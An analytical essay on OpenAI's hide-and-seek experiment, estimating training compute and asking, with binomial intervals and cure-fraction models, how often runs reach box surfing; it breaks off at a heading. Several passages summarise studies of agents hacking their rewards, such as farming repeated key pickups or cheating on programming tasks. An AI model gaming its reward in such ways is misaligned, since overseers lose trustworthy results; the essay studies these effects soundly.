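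The conference reviewed the paper between its first and revised versions, and the captions describing three independent runs are in the revised one. Comparing it with the original would show whether the researchers added the dotted lines later. If they did, they may well have done so because a reviewer asked about variation between runs, and the reply to that reviewer might describe what the lines show.

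The preprint server's submission record gives the dates and file sizes of the two versions, 9,012 kilobytes for the first and 8,908 for the second, but doesn't list changes, so finding them requires comparing the versions directly. The second file is slightly smaller, but it could still contain new curves if the researchers compressed a picture or removed something else.

### What the released code can show

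OpenAI also released code for the experiment, which it has since archived and does not expect to update. OpenAI says the repository contains the code that generates the environments, including the random-room game from the paper and the quadrant and food versions. It also includes several saved policies, which are trained networks that users can load and watch play.

The description does not mention training code, training logs or curves for individual runs. Training logs would be the most useful of these, because they could show how the object statistics changed in each run. Saved networks from many points in training would be better still, because a researcher could run them and watch for surfing.

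A saved policy from the end of training comes from a single run, so it can give only part of the answer. If its seekers ride boxes in the full game, that confirms only that at least one run reached surfing, which the paper already establishes. If they do not, the hiders may be locking every spare box. A researcher could test this by preventing the hiders from locking boxes and seeing whether the seekers begin to surf. This should be fairly easy, because OpenAI built locking as a separate layer on top of the basic environment. The example policy that OpenAI names in its instructions is for the quadrant game, so it does not bear directly on the three main runs.

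Outsiders could in principle use OpenAI's environment code to train new agents and count how many runs reach each stage. They would need their own training system, because OpenAI trained its agents on infrastructure it had built for OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 player, and Dactyl, its robot hand project. Mei and colleagues built such a system, but their account of the game ends at ramp defense. In May 2024, a user asked on the code's issues page whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training code, and the issue was still listed as open.

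### Did only a minority of seeds learn to surf?

The paper's text, OpenAI's post and the two interviews with Baker contain no claim that only a minority of seeds reached box surfing, though its late onset might suggest this. They also contain no claim that every seed did.

For the three plotted runs, "a minority" could only mean one, because the researchers describe box surfing as part of their main result, so at least one run must have reached it. The claim is false for these runs if the dotted lines show that a second run surfed, and true if two runs clearly never did. Even if it is true, we would learn little about any other runs that OpenAI trained and left out of the figures.

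The idea could also come from misreading the appendix table, in which three of the seven set-ups reached all six stages. Those set-ups are different versions of the game, not different seeds of one version, and the researchers deliberately made some of them less varied. The count therefore doesn't measure how often runs of any one version reached all six stages.

A statement from an author, a reply to a reviewer or a set of training logs could settle how many runs learned to surf. It would need to give the number of runs OpenAI trained in the default game, the number that reached box surfing and the length of each run, because a run that stopped before box surfing usually appears should not count as a failure.

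## How much computation one training run took

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* reports that the default agents reached ramp defense after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, and 34 hours of training. Their network had 1.6 million weights, and each update used a batch of 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive time steps. The researchers gave no such figures for box surfing, so the computation needed to reach it has to be calculated.

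The network is very small. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released a year later, has 175 billion weights, more than 100,000 times as many. Training took a lot of computation because the agents played so many games.

### Hours to each stage

Dividing 132.3 million episodes by 34 hours gives about 3.9 million episodes an hour, or nearly 1,100 a second. If training kept up that speed, the time to reach any other stage can be calculated from the number of episodes before it began. OpenAI published only the figures in the table's row for the timed test, and the other frame counts and times are derived.

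| Point in the run | Episodes (million) | Frames (billion) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort building | 25 | 6 | 6 hours |
| Ramp use | 100 | 24 | 26 hours |
| Ramp defense, onset in the main text | 110 | 26 | 28 hours |
| Ramp defense, timed test | 132.3 | 31.7 | 34 hours |
| Box surfing | 380 | 91 | 98 hours |
| Surf defense (Quanta Magazine's onset) | 458 | 110 | 118 hours |
| End of the plotted runs | 500 | 120 | 128 hours, or 5.4 days |

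Constant training speed is a reasonable assumption, at least for the first 34 hours. In a separate comparison, OpenAI also timed the default agents up to ramp use, which took 76.6 million episodes and 19.7 hours, again about 3.9 million episodes an hour. A steady rate makes sense because every episode lasts 240 steps however well the agents play. The simulator may slow down a little when agents push more objects into each other, but OpenAI published no timings from the later stages that would show this.

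The onsets of the stages are less certain than the speed. Ramp defense begins at about 110 million episodes in the main text and 20 percent later in the timed test. Rounding can't fully explain the difference, because ramp use begins earlier in the timed test, at 76.6 million episodes rather than 100 million. The gap between the two stages is 10 million episodes in the text and 56 million in the timed test. The researchers may have used different runs or different rules for when a stage began. If the onset of box surfing is off by 20 or 25 percent, the 98 hours would change by about a day in either direction.

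### Baker's five days

The one outside check on these figures comes from Baker, who told Inverse that the games "were completed within five days", with around 4,000 running in parallel. Benson puts the total at nearly 500 million. At the published speed of 3.9 million games an hour, five days is enough for 467 million, slightly more than the number at which Quanta Magazine says surf defense appeared. Reaching 500 million in that time would require a speed about 7 percent higher, a small difference for a remark to a reporter.

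It also suggests that the 500 million games came from a single run, because three consecutive runs of that length would have taken 16 days.

The figure of 4,000 parallel games is also plausible. Each game would have to finish in about 3.7 seconds, which means simulating 65 time steps a second and choosing every player's action at each step. Mei and colleagues report that, among other games researchers use in this kind of training, StarCraft battles with 27 units ran at 35 frames a second and a football game with 22 players ran at 75. Hide-and-seek has at most six players, so one processor core could plausibly run each game at 65 steps a second.

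### The hardware

OpenAI named its training system, Rapid, but did not give the number or type of processors, the price of a run or the total number of runs. Without the processor details, the 34 hours are a poor guide to how much computation a run took, since a run on 4,000 cores can take as long as one on 40,000 if the larger run uses its processors inefficiently.

In 2023, Mei and colleagues reran the game on their own system, SRL. They write that OpenAI's researchers had not revealed how much computing power they used, so Mei's team could compare SRL's results only with the published hours and episodes.

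They kept the game, the network and the PPO settings the same as OpenAI's. Before using SRL they tried existing training systems, and none could cope with batches of this size. SRL divides the work into three jobs. Actor workers simulate the games, policy workers run the network to choose the players' actions (a step called inference), and trainer workers update the weights. The team tested two arrangements:

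- With CPU inference, the ordinary processor core that simulates a game also runs the network for it.
- With GPU inference, the cores send observations to graphics cards, which choose actions for many games at once. Each core then looks after 20 games and works on the next one while the previous one waits for its actions.

An appendix lists the hardware for each trainer. The totals below are based on that list and count one core per actor worker. All the trainers ran on Nvidia A100 cards, and GPU inference ran on cheaper Nvidia 3090 cards.

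| Batch (chunks) | Trainer cards | CPU inference | GPU inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 4 | 1,920 cores | 480 cores, 8 inference cards |
| 64,000 (OpenAI's default) | 8 | 3,840 cores | 960 cores, 16 inference cards |
| 128,000 | 16 | 7,680 cores | 1,920 cores, 32 inference cards |
| 256,000 | 32 | 15,360 cores | 3,840 cores, 64 inference cards |

The bottom row matches the paper's statement that its largest CPU run used more than 15,000 cores and 32 A100 cards. These are logical cores, two per physical core.

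With CPU inference, SRL runs one game per core, so at OpenAI's default batch size it had 3,840 games running at once, close to Baker's 4,000. Mei and colleagues describe this arrangement as the same architecture as Rapid. OpenAI may therefore have used a few thousand cores for one run. This is a guess based on the similar game counts, and OpenAI's cores may have been slower or shared the work differently.

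SRL reached ramp defense up to three times faster than OpenAI with CPU inference and up to five times faster with GPU inference. If those best ratios held at the default batch size, the 34 hours would shrink to about 11 and 7 hours, respectively. A run with CPU inference would then use about 44,000 core-hours and 90 A100-hours to reach ramp defense. Continuing to 380 million episodes would bring the totals to about 125,000 core-hours and 260 A100-hours. At OpenAI's slower speed, 380 million episodes on the same 3,840 cores would take 375,000 core-hours.

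The speed-up came partly from simulating more frames per second and partly from needing fewer games. Mei and colleagues attribute the drop in games to fresher data. In a large distributed system, the trainers keep updating the weights while the actors play with an older copy, so some of the experience is out of date when it reaches the trainers. Network delays make this worse. The number of episodes needed to reach a given stage therefore depends partly on the training system, and a better system might reach box surfing well before 380 million episodes even with identical rules and settings.

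In the double-size arena, where learning ramp defense took nearly twice as long, doubling the number of machines (from the third row of the table to the fourth) halved the training time with CPU inference but barely changed it with GPU inference.

SRL's published results, which end at ramp defense, also don't include the number of hide-and-seek runs, although Mei and colleagues averaged five runs for each of their Atari and football benchmarks.

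### Arithmetic operations

Researchers often compare training runs by total arithmetic operations, because that number doesn't depend on how many machines shared the work. There seems to be no published estimate for hide-and-seek. OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 player trained on the same infrastructure as hide-and-seek, used 6.7 × 10²² operations on 1,536 processors, according to *Training cluster size*, a table from Epoch AI, which tracks the growth of AI.

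Passing one observation through the hide-and-seek network takes at least one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 3.2 million operations. Learning from that observation takes roughly three times as many, for a total of about 13 million. A game has four players on average if all team sizes are equally likely, so the 91 billion frames up to box surfing contain about 365 billion player-steps. Multiplying the two gives a crude estimate of close to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 14,000th of OpenAI Five's total.

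This estimate is certainly too low. The network reuses some of its weights for every box, ramp and player in view, PPO commonly trains on the same experience more than once, and the estimate leaves out the physics simulation. Still, one hide-and-seek run took little computation by the standards of OpenAI's largest projects in 2019. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, OpenAI Five would have used over a hundred times as much.

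### What happened when OpenAI changed the scale

Repeating a run takes a lot of computation, partly because smaller runs may not show the same behavior. OpenAI called large-scale training "critical" to progress through the stages and tested this by changing the batch size. Agents trained with batches of 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 chunks all reached ramp defense in a broadly similar number of episodes, though the larger batches took far less time. With 8,000 or 16,000 chunks, the agents never reached it "in the allotted number of episodes", which the post does not give.

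Batch size matters because each update averages over the whole batch. Most of what happens in a game is noise, such as a hider getting caught because of an unlucky layout, or a seeker winning because someone else's box was in the wrong place. With eight times as much experience, the random error in the average is a little under three times smaller, so it is easier to detect a small but real advantage, such as that of locking a ramp early. Above some size, the error is already small enough, and a bigger batch mainly saves time because more machines can play at once. The results are consistent with this, with the threshold somewhere between 16,000 and 32,000 chunks.

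The number of weights also seems to have mattered. VentureBeat's *OpenAI and DeepMind teach AI to work as a team*, a September 2019 news report, describes a test in which going from 0.5 million to 5.8 million weights improved sample efficiency by a factor of 2.2, meaning the larger network needed fewer than half as many games. The revised paper does not include this test, so the figure probably comes from the first version. The larger network did not necessarily take less computation to train, because it has nearly 12 times as many weights to use at every step.

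Two further tests changed the design of the networks but not the batch. In the first, the researchers gave the value network only what the player could see. Agents trained this way reached ramp use after 89.2 million episodes and 22.1 hours, 16 percent more episodes than the default agents needed. They got no further with the same computing budget. Ramp defense may be hard to learn without the full view because a hider locks a ramp during the preparation phase but benefits only many steps later, when a seeker it cannot see fails to bring one.

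The second test replaced self-attention, the part of the network that weighs objects against one another, with a simpler step that pools them together. The agents needed 10 percent more episodes to reach ramp defense, 145.4 million, but got there three hours sooner, after 30.8 hours, because the simpler network ran faster.

All of these tests stopped at or before ramp defense, which came about a third of the way to box surfing. They therefore don't cover the rest of the training, in which seekers had to discover that they could ride a box. Nobody has published a measurement of how batch size, network size or the value network's inputs affect that discovery.

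The earlier results don't settle the matter either. A batch of 64,000 chunks holds 640,000 time steps, or about 700 to 2,700 complete games, depending on whether OpenAI counted each player's steps separately. If a seeker surfed by accident once in 3.2 million games, the invented odds used in the discussion of the five-part maneuver, it would happen in fewer than one batch in a thousand. A larger batch would contain such an accident more often but would average it with more ordinary play. A smaller batch would give it more weight in a single update, but noise in the next few updates might then erase what the network had learned. It is hard to predict which effect would matter more, and the answer could differ from the one for ramp defense, where useful accidents are presumably much more common.

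A modest change in the arena's layout can greatly change how much training a behavior that emerges late requires. In one variant of OpenAI's experiment, food kept reappearing at random places in a central square, and hiders did best by building a fort around the whole square. They learned this after about 45 billion samples when the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, and after 15 billion when they were a sixth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

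OpenAI also trained agents in a version of the game with food in a fixed area. It plotted about 400 million episodes of that training, some 103 hours at the default speed, and reported four stages, ending with ramp defense. Box surfing appeared in the main game at about 380 million episodes, so a modest delay in the food version would have kept it off the plot. Repeating the batch-size test for box surfing would mean training every version well past 380 million episodes, which would take more than four days per run at the default speed.

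## What three runs can show about how often a strategy appears

Suppose OpenAI trained one more run of the published game with the same rules, network and training settings but a new seed, and stopped it after 500 million episodes. Let p be the probability that its seekers would learn to surf, or equivalently the share of runs that would reach surfing if OpenAI trained thousands like it. The three runs in the paper's main figure are a small sample of such runs, and the number that reached surfing is useful mainly as an estimate of p.

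The probability of box surfing, p, depends on the whole training setup, including the batch size, the physics and the training budget (the number of episodes after which the researchers stop a run). So runs of OpenAI's altered games can't be added to the sample. They bring the number of known surfing runs to at least four, but p may differ between versions of the game, and OpenAI never published how many runs failed.

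### Intervals for a count out of three

If the runs are independent and each reaches box surfing with probability p, then all three reach it with probability p³, exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), exactly one with probability 3p(1 − p)², and none with probability (1 − p)³. When p is one half, the chance that all three reach it is one in eight.

Working backward from a count to p gives a range of values. The usual exact method, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, excludes values of p that would make the observed count too surprising. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) defines the range by two tails. For a 95 percent interval, a value of p is too low if it gives less than a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, and too high if it gives less than a 2.5 percent chance of a count at least as low.

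If all three runs reach surfing, the 95 percent interval for p, the probability that a run reaches surfing, is 29 to 100 percent. The lower end solves p³ = 0.025, and the upper end is 100 percent because no value of p is too high to fit the result. If one run out of three reaches surfing, the interval is 0.8 to 91 percent. Its lower end solves 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.025, and its upper end solves (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = 0.025. By symmetry, the interval is 0 to 71 percent for no surfing runs and 9 to 99.2 percent for two.

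| Runs that surf | Exact 95% interval for p | Bayesian 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 to 71% | 1 to 60% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 to 91% | 7 to 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 9 to 99% | 19 to 93% |
| 3 of 3 | 29 to 100% | 40 to 99% |

Since at least one of the plotted runs surfed, the top row cannot be OpenAI's result, but any of the other three could be.

All four exact intervals contain every value between 29 and 71 percent, so no result from three runs can rule out that surfing appears in a third, half, or two thirds of runs. If all three runs reached surfing, that would be good evidence against it being a rare accident, but it would still be compatible with 70 percent of runs never reaching it within the budget.

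The exact method's intervals contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that they are often wider than necessary. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) finds that the excess width is largest in small and medium-sized samples. It prefers a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about p and updates it on the count. The right-hand column of the table uses a Bayesian method with the prior belief that all values of p are equally likely. Its intervals are narrower, but after a unanimous result the interval still runs from 40 to 99 percent.

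### How the budget changes the count

Suppose three runs would reach box surfing after 340, 420 and 560 million episodes (invented numbers). The count would be 0 of 3 if training stopped at 200 million episodes, 1 of 3 at 400 million, 2 of 3 at 500 million and 3 of 3 at 600 million. A run that did not reach surfing might therefore have reached it with more training.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes a side experiment in which seekers score by eating food and hiders try to stop them. The researchers penalized hiders for standing too close to the walls after the preparation phase. After about 70 billion samples of training, the hiders learned to push the frozen seekers into a corner during that phase and wall them in with boxes. The trick appeared after 35 billion samples without the penalty, and after 140 billion when the penalty applied for the whole episode. If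 OpenAI had stopped all three versions at 100 billion samples, it would have seen the trick in two of them, and at 50 billion in only one.

The wording of a negative result matters for the same reason. The paper reports that training with the two smallest batch sizes "never converged". The blog post's phrase, "in the allotted number of episodes", is safer because a longer run might have converged.

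*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats, on a small scale, an earlier experiment on preventing reward hacking, where an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. Its runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, against roughly a million in the original, and most settings had a single seed. The agents did not hack the reward, but the paper warns that longer training might bring hacking back, and that "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". Similarly, seekers that have not yet faced a ramp defense may not have had the opportunity to develop box surfing.

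### Not yet, or never

Here is a hypothetical case. One run of three surfs by 500 million episodes, and all three reached ramp defense at 110 million. Suppose also that from then on every run has the same small chance of discovering surfing in each episode, however long it has already gone without. Over the 390 million episodes between ramp defense and the end of training, two thirds of the runs fail to find it. Over the next 390 million, two thirds of the remaining runs fail again. The share of runs that surf by episode T, counted in millions, is then

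1 − (2/3)^((T − 110) / 390)

This gives 56 percent by 890 million episodes and 80 percent by 1.67 billion. In this model every run eventually reaches box surfing, so a figure like "one in three" depends on how long the runs were trained and is not a fixed property of the game.

Another model assumes that some runs get stuck and never reach box surfing. In the simpler quadrant game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, hiders dragged the only ramp into their room and blocked the doors. If hiders in the full game settled into hiding both ramps this way, the seekers would have nothing to climb and might not surf even after another billion episodes. The table compares the constant-chance model with two models in which some runs are stuck. In the last column, every run that can surf has done so by 500 million episodes.

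| Training budget (million episodes) | No runs stuck | Half the runs stuck | Two thirds stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 890 | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| 1,670 | 80% | 49% | 33% |

At 500 million episodes the three models are identical. Medical statisticians know the problem well, because some patients in a cancer trial are cured and others have simply not relapsed yet. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces the standard model back to Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952). In that model, the share of patients still free of relapse at time t is

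c + (1 − c) × S(t)

where c is the cured share and S(t) is the share of the others who have not relapsed by t. For hide-and-seek, c would be the share of runs that are stuck. If follow-up is too short, *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) warns, no analysis can recover c from the data, because different values of c fit equally well.

One way to check whether some runs would never surf is to plot the share that have not surfed yet and see whether it levels off above zero. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) cautions that judging this plateau by eye can overestimate the "cured" share, which here means the runs that would never surf. With three runs the check is nearly useless, because the curve can only fall in steps of a third and looks flat between them.

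To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to keep training the runs that had not surfed. Continuing the two hypothetical runs to 890 million episodes would not be enough, because under the constant-chance model there would still be a 44 percent chance that neither surfed. That chance would not fall below 5 percent until about 1.9 billion episodes, which would take more than two extra weeks per run at OpenAI's speed.

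More runs would help more than longer ones. If 10 of 30 runs surf by 500 million episodes and the researcher trains the other 20 to 890 million, the constant-chance model predicts that about seven of them will learn to surf during the extra training. If none did, that would be strong evidence against the model, which gives that outcome a probability of about 3 in 10,000.

Watching the players would also help, and it takes far fewer resources. A run whose hiders leave the ramps at the edge probably just hasn't reached box surfing yet. If the hiders have hidden both ramps inside the fort in nearly every game for 200 million episodes, that is a visible reason for the run to be stuck.

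The constant chance is a simplification. Seekers may get better at handling boxes over time, which would make surfing more likely with each episode, or their play may become less varied, which would make accidental discoveries rarer. The estimate of p is also very rough. One run in three by 500 million episodes is compatible with any p from 1 to 91 percent, which gives a chance of anywhere from 2 to 99 percent by 890 million.

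Some researchers test whether a behavior would appear with more training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that agents trained on easier programming tasks hacked their reward less often. The easier tasks might only have delayed the hacking, so the researchers doubled the length of all those runs, from 400 to 800 steps. Hacking rates hardly changed, and they concluded that the lower rate was real. Doubling the training length is a sensible first test for box surfing too, though it would miss a discovery that typically takes four times as long.

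### The number of runs and their price

If a behavior appears in a run with probability p, the chance of missing it in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs enough runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. For a behavior that appears in one run in ten, that means at least 29 runs. The table shows the training required for several values of p if every run lasts 380 million episodes (about 91 billion frames), the point at which surfing reportedly began. The last column assumes OpenAI's training speed and one run at a time.

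| True share of runs | Runs needed | Frames (trillion) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 days |
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 1.3 | 57 days |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.6 | 118 days |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 5.4 | 240 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 27 | 3.3 years |

With a limit of 380 million episodes, any run slightly slower than the reported pace would count as a failure. Training the 29 runs to 500 million episodes each would take 3.5 trillion frames.

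Estimating how often a behavior appears can also take many more runs than seeing it once. If none of 29 runs produced surfing, the exact interval for p would be 0 to 12 percent. If about half of the 29 produced it, the interval would be nearly 40 points wide. It takes roughly 100 runs, or 9 trillion frames, to estimate a p near one half to within 10 points either way.

These numbers are large but plausible for a laboratory. Mei and colleagues had a cluster with 32 Nvidia A100s and 64 machines that each had 128 physical cores and an Nvidia 3090. At OpenAI's default batch size, it could handle four runs at once. If their best speed-up, five times OpenAI's speed with GPU inference, held until surfing appeared, each run would take about 20 hours, and 29 runs would fit into a week. The 29 runs would use about 550,000 core-hours to simulate the games and 4,500 A100-hours to train the networks.

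### A study that counted run by run

Researchers can do many more training runs in smaller worlds. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for hide-and-seek. The agent moves around a small grid, picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. It gets a reward for reaching the goal. It also has three artificial needs that grow at every step, and it earns extra reward for relieving them by seeing something new, picking up an object, or opening or closing a door.

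An agent can exploit this reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, gaining a little relief each time without ever reaching the goal. Metoyer calls this farming. In the main experiments, every setting had 20 seeds, each trained for 2 million steps. A run counted as farming if, at the end of training, the agent did not reliably solve the task and repeated a rewarded action more than five times per episode. From the third round of experiments onward, Metoyer wrote down predictions and scoring rules before training began. Metoyer published the counts with Clopper-Pearson intervals.

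| Growth of each need per step | Runs that farmed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 | 0 to 17% |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 | 6 to 44% |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 | 23 to 68% |
| 1/40, new seeds | 9 of 20 | 23 to 68% |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 | 68 to 99% |

The 1/40 setting is the most instructive for hide-and-seek. Two earlier batches of ten runs, which Metoyer scored afterward by the later rule, had 5 and 6 runs that farmed, bringing the total to 29 of 60, or 48 percent. At that rate, all three runs in a three-run experiment would have the same result about one time in four. About half of those experiments would suggest that agents always farm and the rest that they never do, although a run is about as likely to farm as not.

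The count also depended on whether PPO rescaled the advantages in each batch to a common spread, as implementations often do. Across three sizes of the extra reward, 27 of 60 runs farmed it with this rescaling on and none of 60 did with it off, though the loophole was there in both cases. So a count of surfing runs from someone else's training system may estimate a different p, even if that system uses OpenAI's exact rules.

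An early version of Metoyer's scoring rule wrongly labeled all ten runs in a control group as farmers, even though repeats earned no reward there. Those agents had wandered around until time ran out, picking things up along the way. In another task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, none of 80 runs farmed at the end of training, but the typical run had gone through an early period of picking up the key many times per episode. A count taken only at the end of training would miss that period, and it could also miss surfing if the hiders had since learned to lock the boxes.

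Reaching box surfing in hide-and-seek took about 45,000 times as many steps as the 2 million in a grid run, and the grid has no opponent whose behavior changes during training. Chance may therefore matter either more or less in hide-and-seek than in the grid.

The timing of an exploit also varies between runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs of language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. For each of eight training recipes, they repeatedly split ten runs in half and used five to predict the median onset of the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average and by 45 percent for the worst recipe. An error of 23.5 percent on box surfing's 380 million episodes would be about 90 million episodes.

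Deng and colleagues score a run that never reaches the threshold as having its onset at the last step of training. This is convenient, but it blurs the difference between a late onset and none. For one recipe, with a lower learning rate, five runs predicted the other five with zero error. That would happen if hacking never became dominant in any of them, because every run would be given the same final step as its onset. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a better notation, writing "360+" for an onset after step 360.

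### What OpenAI would need to report

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI safety testing, a defensible report of reward hacking should state, among other things, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behavior persists after the researchers close the loophole.

The count itself needs very little space. Here is what a complete account of three runs could look like, with invented numbers.

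| Stage | Runs that reached it | Onset in each run (million episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp defense | 3 of 3 | 104, 112, 131 |
| Box surfing | 2 of 3 | 365, 440, 500+ |
| Surf defense | 1 of 3 | 450, 500+, 500+ |

The account would also need the number of runs the researchers started, including any they abandoned. Suppose they trained twelve runs, each with a 20 percent chance of reaching box surfing, and plotted the three that got furthest. The chance that all three plotted runs reached box surfing would be 44 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for three runs chosen in advance.

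How the researchers decided when to stop also affects how to read "500+". If they fixed 500 million episodes beforehand, it can be taken at face value. If they watched the curves and stopped soon after one run reached the sixth stage, that run determined how long the others trained, and slower runs would look like failures. Researchers should also report any run that crashed or was restarted from a saved network, because two runs that continue from the same saved network share their earlier training and are not independent.

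## Whether box surfing was bound to appear

The claim that box surfing was bound to appear could mean any of four things, and the published evidence supports some of them much better than others. In the table, p is again the probability that a run reaches surfing.

| Claim | What it means for p | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Every run finds it within the budget | p is close to 1 at 500 million episodes | dozens of runs of the published game, with almost no failures |
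| Every run finds it eventually | p climbs to 1 as training goes on | late runs that surf once training continues, and no run that gets stuck for good |
| The rules make it possible and profitable | p can be anything, even tiny | one surfing run, and a better score for seekers that surf |
| Someone finds it after enough runs | p is above 0 | one surfing run, plus an estimate of p to say how many runs are enough |

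If box surfing appears in every run by 500 million episodes, the other three claims follow, but those three could be true without it appearing in every run. Seekers could benefit from surfing and still never discover it.

Box surfing is possible, since at least one run in OpenAI's experiment reached it. There is also good evidence that it helps the seekers. After the seekers learned to surf, the hiders began to spend part of their short preparation phase locking boxes they did not need. PPO reinforces actions that turn out better than expected, so the hiders were presumably losing points to surfers. A researcher could measure the benefit directly by having trained seekers play against hiders that lock the ramps but not the boxes, and comparing the seekers' scores with and without the ability to grab while standing on a box.

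The claims about every run are much harder to establish. The best argument for them has four premises:

1. Ramp defense takes away the seekers' only tool.
2. The physics leaves them one profitable answer, which is to ride a box.
3. Players that act partly at random will sooner or later try it.
4. The learning algorithm keeps what works.

If all four hold in every run, every run ends up surfing.

### Does every run get to ramp defense?

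The argument assumes a situation that some versions of the game never produce. In OpenAI's appendix, all three set-ups with randomly placed walls went through six stages. None of the four without walls got past ramp defense, and in two of those the hiders learned only to run away using boxes as movable shields.

Walls probably matter because they reduce the number of boxes a fort needs. In OpenAI's illustration of box surfing, a lone hider locks both ramps and still has time to close its fort, because it needs only two boxes and an interior wall. In an open arena, it would need at least three boxes and have the same 96 steps to place them.

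*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also reports that two smaller design choices can "drastically increase" the number of games that training needs: the minimum number of elongated boxes, and whether each agent has its own lock or shares one with its team. A run with an unfavorable choice of either might still have been building its first forts when the researchers stopped it. It is therefore safe to assume that runs reached ramp defense only if they used the published game or a close variant, with large enough batches.

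### Is surfing the only answer?

Seekers had at least one other unplanned way to gain height. OpenAI's list of surprising behaviors, reproduced by the technology news site Packt Hub, includes seekers launching themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. A ramp that hiders have locked at the edge of the arena is usually in the wrong place for this, so launching is not a real alternative to surfing once hiders defend the ramps. But the launching trick makes it harder to be confident that surfing was the only one left.

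The researchers call the strategy space "inherently bounded" and doubt that agents will get beyond the six stages. This is plausible, since players can only move, grab and lock, and the arena contains only boxes, ramps and walls. However, the researchers had earlier believed that ramp defense would be the last stage.

Box surfing could also stop being useful before any seeker discovers it. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a small version of hide-and-seek whose equilibrium they knew in advance. The game has two hiders, one seeker, a room with a door, one ramp and one box. The agents progressed through running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defense, then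 reached the equilibrium. If the hiders have secured the ramp and shut the door with the only box, the seeker has no box to surf on.

In the full game, the best play for hiders probably includes locking the spare boxes as well as the ramps. Even a proof that training always ends in best play would not show that every run includes a stage of box surfing. Before any seeker had surfed, the hiders in one run might get into the habit of locking every box within reach, because an extra locked box sometimes strengthens a fort. The seekers in that run would never learn to surf, because surfing would never have earned them any reward.

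This shortcut is less likely because small teams of hiders often don't have time to lock everything. Seekers facing one or two hiders would still find a loose box in many games, whatever the hiders' habits.

### Will exploration find it?

The network gives every available action some probability, and OpenAI's training objective includes a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions spread out. So any sequence of moves that the physics allows, including box surfing, has some chance of happening in a game where the objects are in suitable places, though that chance can be extremely small. The appendix of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* calls the discovery of tool use "a difficult exploration problem", because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward.

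Chen and colleagues show how severe this can be with a game of repeated rock-paper-scissors between two players. The first player scores only by winning all n rounds, and any loss or draw ends the game with no score for either side. A player choosing at random wins a round one time in three, so it wins all n about once in 3ⁿ games. That is once in 59,049 games with ten rounds, and once in about 129 million with 17.

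They then let training start from later rounds. If an agent first practices the last round, then the last two, and so on back to the beginning, the number of games it needs grows linearly with n instead of exponentially. The equivalent in hide-and-seek would be to start some games with a seeker already standing on a loose box.

Their training method does something similar. It stores situations that players have already been in and starts seven in ten games from one of them. It favors situations where the estimates of the final score are changing quickly or disagree with each other, because players still have the most to learn from these. In the small version of hide-and-seek, agents trained this way reached the equilibrium with half as many samples as agents trained by ordinary self-play. The number of games before a strategy appears therefore depends on the training method as well as the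 rules, and a different method might have produced box surfing well before 380 million episodes. But players would still have to discover box surfing by accident the first time, because the method reuses only situations that some player has already reached.

Even unlimited training doesn't guarantee that a seeker will surf by accident if the chance of it shrinks over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seeker has a 1 in 100 million chance of surfing by accident in each game. If that chance stays the same, every run eventually has such an accident. If it halves every 50 million games because the seekers' play becomes more settled, the expected number of accidents over an endless run is about 0.7, and 49 percent of runs never have one. So whether every run eventually finds surfing depends on how much randomness the seekers keep, and the bonus for spread-out actions is a reason to think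 they keep some.

The long wait before surfing casts doubt on the claim that every run finds it within the budget. If surfing starts with an accident that is equally likely in every game, and the average wait is the 270 million games between ramp defense and surfing, about 24 percent of runs would still not be surfing at 500 million episodes. The chance that all three plotted runs reached it by then would be about 45 percent.

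Steady improvement could also explain the wait. The seekers may have gradually become better at handling boxes until riding one was only a small step from what they already did. Different runs would then start surfing at similar times, and nearly all of them might do so before 500 million episodes. A single onset figure fits both steady improvement and a lucky accident. Separate onsets for the three runs would help distinguish them, because lucky accidents should be more widely scattered.

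### Will learning keep it?

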